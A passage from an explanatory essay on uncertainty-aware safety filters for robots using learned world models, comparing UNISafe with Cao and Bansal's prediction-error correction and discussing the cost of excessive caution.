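Each kind of information reduced failures by roughly the same amount, and combining them worked better than either alone, so examples of failure still helped a filter that treated unfamiliar states as dangerous. The broader measure, which didn't separate epistemic uncertainty from chance, led to slightly fewer failures, though the difference is small enough to be luck. It also left far more tasks unfinished.

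Seo and colleagues also adapted two methods that lower the predicted value of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty. These were less effective, failing in 33 and 41 percent of trials. Seo and colleagues explain that lowering the values moves the boundary between safe and unsafe, so a negative value no longer reliably means that failure is unavoidable.

On the same task, a policy trained with a soft penalty like MOPO's failed in 63 percent of trials. Adding UNISafe reduced failures to 26 percent, with another 33 percent of trials unfinished. On a harder version with blocks of different sizes, weights and friction, the failure rate fell from 95 to 36 percent. These results support using a firm limit instead of a penalty that enough reward can outweigh, although 36 percent is still a very high failure rate.

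The last test used a real robot arm and Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. The training data included 480 successful attempts, 90 collapses and 150 random movements that didn't touch the tower. The researchers replayed the movements from 50 other attempts in which the tower had fallen. With a filter that accounted only for recorded failures, the robot failed in 82 percent of these replays. With UNISafe, it failed in 8 percent.

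If even the backup policy's action has an uncertainty above ε, UNISafe no longer has a reliable way to avoid danger, so the robot stops and can ask for help. In demonstrations, the robot continued when the target block was a different colour but stopped when the scene changed more drastically. As with Plaut's option to abstain, this helps only where stopping is safe.

### When the networks agree on the wrong answer

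A filter that relies on disagreement cannot detect an error that all its networks share. Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrate this with a simulated car in *When World Models Lie*. They trained its world model on 1,500 ordinary drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's uncertainty was no higher inside the zone than outside and stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

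The delivery robot could have the same problem if its wheels slip on the ledge only under a heavy load, because every network may have learned to ignore the load. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the filter classifies the situation as familiar.

Cao and Bansal respond by comparing the world model's predictions with what actually happens. At each step, their filter does the following:

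1. It measures the distance between the internal state that the model predicted and the one it infers from the new camera image.
2. It uses recent errors to set a radius q. If the latest error was larger than the current radius, the method adjusts towards a larger one. Otherwise, it can reduce it.
3. It predicts the next state, ẑ, and searches for the least safe state within that radius.

The corrected safety value is

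V̄(ẑ) = min V(z), over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ min(q, q_max)

where V is the original safety value and q_max limits how far the search can go. If V is 0.5 at the predicted state but −0.2 at a state within the radius, the filter uses −0.2 and the backup policy takes over. The filter starts with the largest radius because it doesn't yet know how accurate the model is.

In the slippery zone, the prediction errors rose sharply, the radius grew, and the car turned away before it reached the obstacle. Cao and Bansal also tested a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and replayed throws that had missed. When they gave the world model out-of-date camera images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. They suggest that UNISafe didn't respond strongly enough because the old images still looked familiar.

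One limit of the correction is that the robot becomes more cautious only after making a wrong prediction. In the slippery zone, the car had time to notice the error and steer away, but on the ledge, the robot's first unexpected slip could make it fall. A similar floor in the corridor might give an earlier warning, but only if the same fault affected both the corridor and the ledge.

The other limit is that the guarantee covers how often the model's error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot has an accident. With the settings for the tomato experiment, the theorem gives at least 75 percent confidence that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 45 percent of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks in longer runs. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration recordings, which may not hold once the filter starts changing the robot's actions. Cao and Bansal describe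 their method as reactive and say that it provides no formal guarantee of safety.

### The price of caution

Most unfamiliar things are harmless, but a robot that treats novelty as danger could stop for a new carpet, an oddly shaped parcel or a Christmas tree in the corridor. Seo and colleagues ran into this problem in the task with the circle. The car was safe once it drove out of the square, but there was little data from that area, so the filter would have counted it as a failure. They solved this by tracking the car's true position and switching off the uncertainty penalty outside the square. This fix required knowing in advance which unfamiliar places were safe, and designers of a real robot often wouldn't know that.

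Cao and Bansal found a more serious case in a simulation where a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they disturbed the world model's timing or its camera images, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of all the filters, but it often left the task unfinished. It repeatedly classified the arm's situation as unfamiliar and called the backup policy until the arm stalled. Their own filter had more failures than UNISafe under these disturbances but completed more tasks.

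The usual reply is that missing a danger does far more harm than a false alarm. A robot that stops unnecessarily can try again later, while a person injured by a falling robot may never recover. This argument is good when stopping is safe and alarms are rare enough for people to take them seriously. If the robot stops at every carpet, its owners may raise the threshold or turn the filter off, and the car experiment shows how much protection a small change can remove.

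An agent that can only use its log cannot avoid some of this loss. Kidambi and colleagues prove that if the best policy sometimes reaches situations the data doesn't cover, then in some environments every learning method must lose reward. In the ledge example, no algorithm can work out from the corridor log whether staying off the ledge is worth the lost time.

Caution also keeps the robot from collecting the data that would show whether it was too cautious. Seo and colleagues suggest that future systems could use their uncertainty measure as a reward for exploration. Like Hansen and Wang's curiosity reward, this reward would attract the robot to undiscovered hazards, so the robot would need separate protection while it explored.

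The robot can use SafeOpt where danger changes gradually and the robot can measure it, or Cohen and Hutter's method where a mentor can safely go first. A simpler option is for the robot to stop and show its caretaker what it has found. She can approve a new carpet in a few seconds, and the designers can add recordings of it to the training data. She can approve the ledge only if she knows more about the floor than the robot does, or has a safe way to test it.
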